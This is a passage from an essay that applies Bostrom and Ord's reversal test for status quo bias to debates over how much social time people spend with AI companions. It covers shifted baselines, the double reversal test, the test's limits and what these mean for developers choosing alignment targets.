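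It fits younger people even less well. A woman who grew up with AI companions has no earlier view to compare with her current one. If researchers tell her that her idea of friendship came partly from a chatbot, she may reply that her parents got theirs partly from television. Also, nobody has yet traced a lasting change in a population's values to AI, so researchers can't yet tell people that AI caused one.

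### The reversal test

Someone who dislikes the growing acceptance of AI companions may simply be attached to the way things are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) presents a way to detect status quo bias, which it defines as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo.

Their evidence for this bias includes a survey of electricity customers in California. One group had much more reliable service than the other, and customers in both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% chose the other group's more reliable service.

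Bostrom and Ord developed the test for debates about raising human intelligence. Someone who thinks an increase would have bad consequences overall should consider whether a decrease would have good ones. If she thinks both would be bad, she has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. Few of the many possible levels can be, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. If she has no explanation, she has reason to suspect she is biased.

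Suppose people in 2026 spend 10% of their social time with AI companions. A critic who thinks 20% would be worse passes the test if she also thinks 5% would be better, because she is not defending the present level. Bostrom and Ord say the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass for a similar reason. He opposes genetic enhancement of children, and he also seems to think parents already have too much influence over what their children are like.

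If the critic thinks that both 5% and 20% would be worse, she needs a reason. Bostrom and Ord discuss four reasons people might give in the debate about intelligence. The middle column shows how they apply to companions.

| Reason to stay at the present level | For AI companions | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution has already found the best level | Humans evolved to rely on one another | Living conditions have changed, and evolution favours reproduction over wellbeing |
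| The transition would cost too much | Friendships take years to rebuild | The cost comes once, but a benefit may be permanent |
| The possible losses are too great | People may forget how to make friends | There may be unexpected gains too |
| People might become so different that the change would not benefit those alive now | A person with very different attachments might hardly be the same person | Children change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks that is bad for them |

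The first reason is weaker for companions than it looks, because chatbots are far too recent for evolution to have determined how much time people should spend with them. The harm done during the transition is a better reason, since a person who lets her friendships lapse may not be able to get them back, but it supports going slowly as much as it supports stopping.

The test can also reveal a shifted baseline. Suppose most people in 2026 think 10% is about right, and by 2036 the figure has reached 30% and most people think that is about right. Unless conditions have changed enough to move the best level, at least one group is probably favouring what it is used to. The test can't show which, so it challenges researchers who treat 2026 as the proper standard as much as it challenges people who are comfortable in 2036.

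A person can pass the test and still be wrong, because the test can detect a position that rests on habit but not terrible values that are held consistently. In the United States of 1850, a moderate who opposed both abolishing slavery and extending it would have had to explain why the existing amount was best. A slaveholder who wanted to extend slavery to new territories would have passed easily.

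Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test, for cases where someone defends the present level by pointing to the costs or risks of change. They imagine that a poison in the water supply threatens to lower everyone's intelligence, and that people take a permanent treatment to make up for it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were at the start. Poisoning the water again to prevent this would be absurd. If the result is good, it would probably have been good to take the treatment even without the poison.

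A version for AI companions might start with a village whose young people leave for work. The remaining residents' weekly hours of company drop from ten to seven, and AI companions supply the missing three. When the young people come back, the total could rise to thirteen. If the residents would be wrong to get rid of the companions then, there is a case for companions even in a village that nobody has left.

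This argument fails because it treats an hour with a companion and an hour with a friend as interchangeable, which the critic denies. Time with companions may also reduce time with friends, since residents who are used to spending three evenings a week with a companion may not go out to meet the people who have returned.

The reversal test works only for something that varies by degrees, such as intelligence or hours of company. It does not apply where people disagree about whether two things are of the same kind. Bostrom and Ord also concede that the test tends to be less decisive for large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to include one that is better than those around it. It would therefore help less in judging a shift to a society where most people had no human friends than in judging a smaller change. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition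 to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they missed a reply available to defenders of the status quo.

The three tests can also give different results. A man may know that a company built his companion to keep him talking, still prefer it to his old friends, and have nobody to collect him from hospital. He endorses the change with full knowledge of its cause, but it has left him worse off in at least one way. If he would welcome even more time with his companion, he also passes the reversal test. Many countries deal with a similar conflict over smoking by warning adults of the harm, leaving the choice to them, and banning sales to children. That policy doesn't require anyone to decide whether a contented smoker has the right values, but a developer who uses this man's preferences to set an alignment target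 has to decide whether he does.
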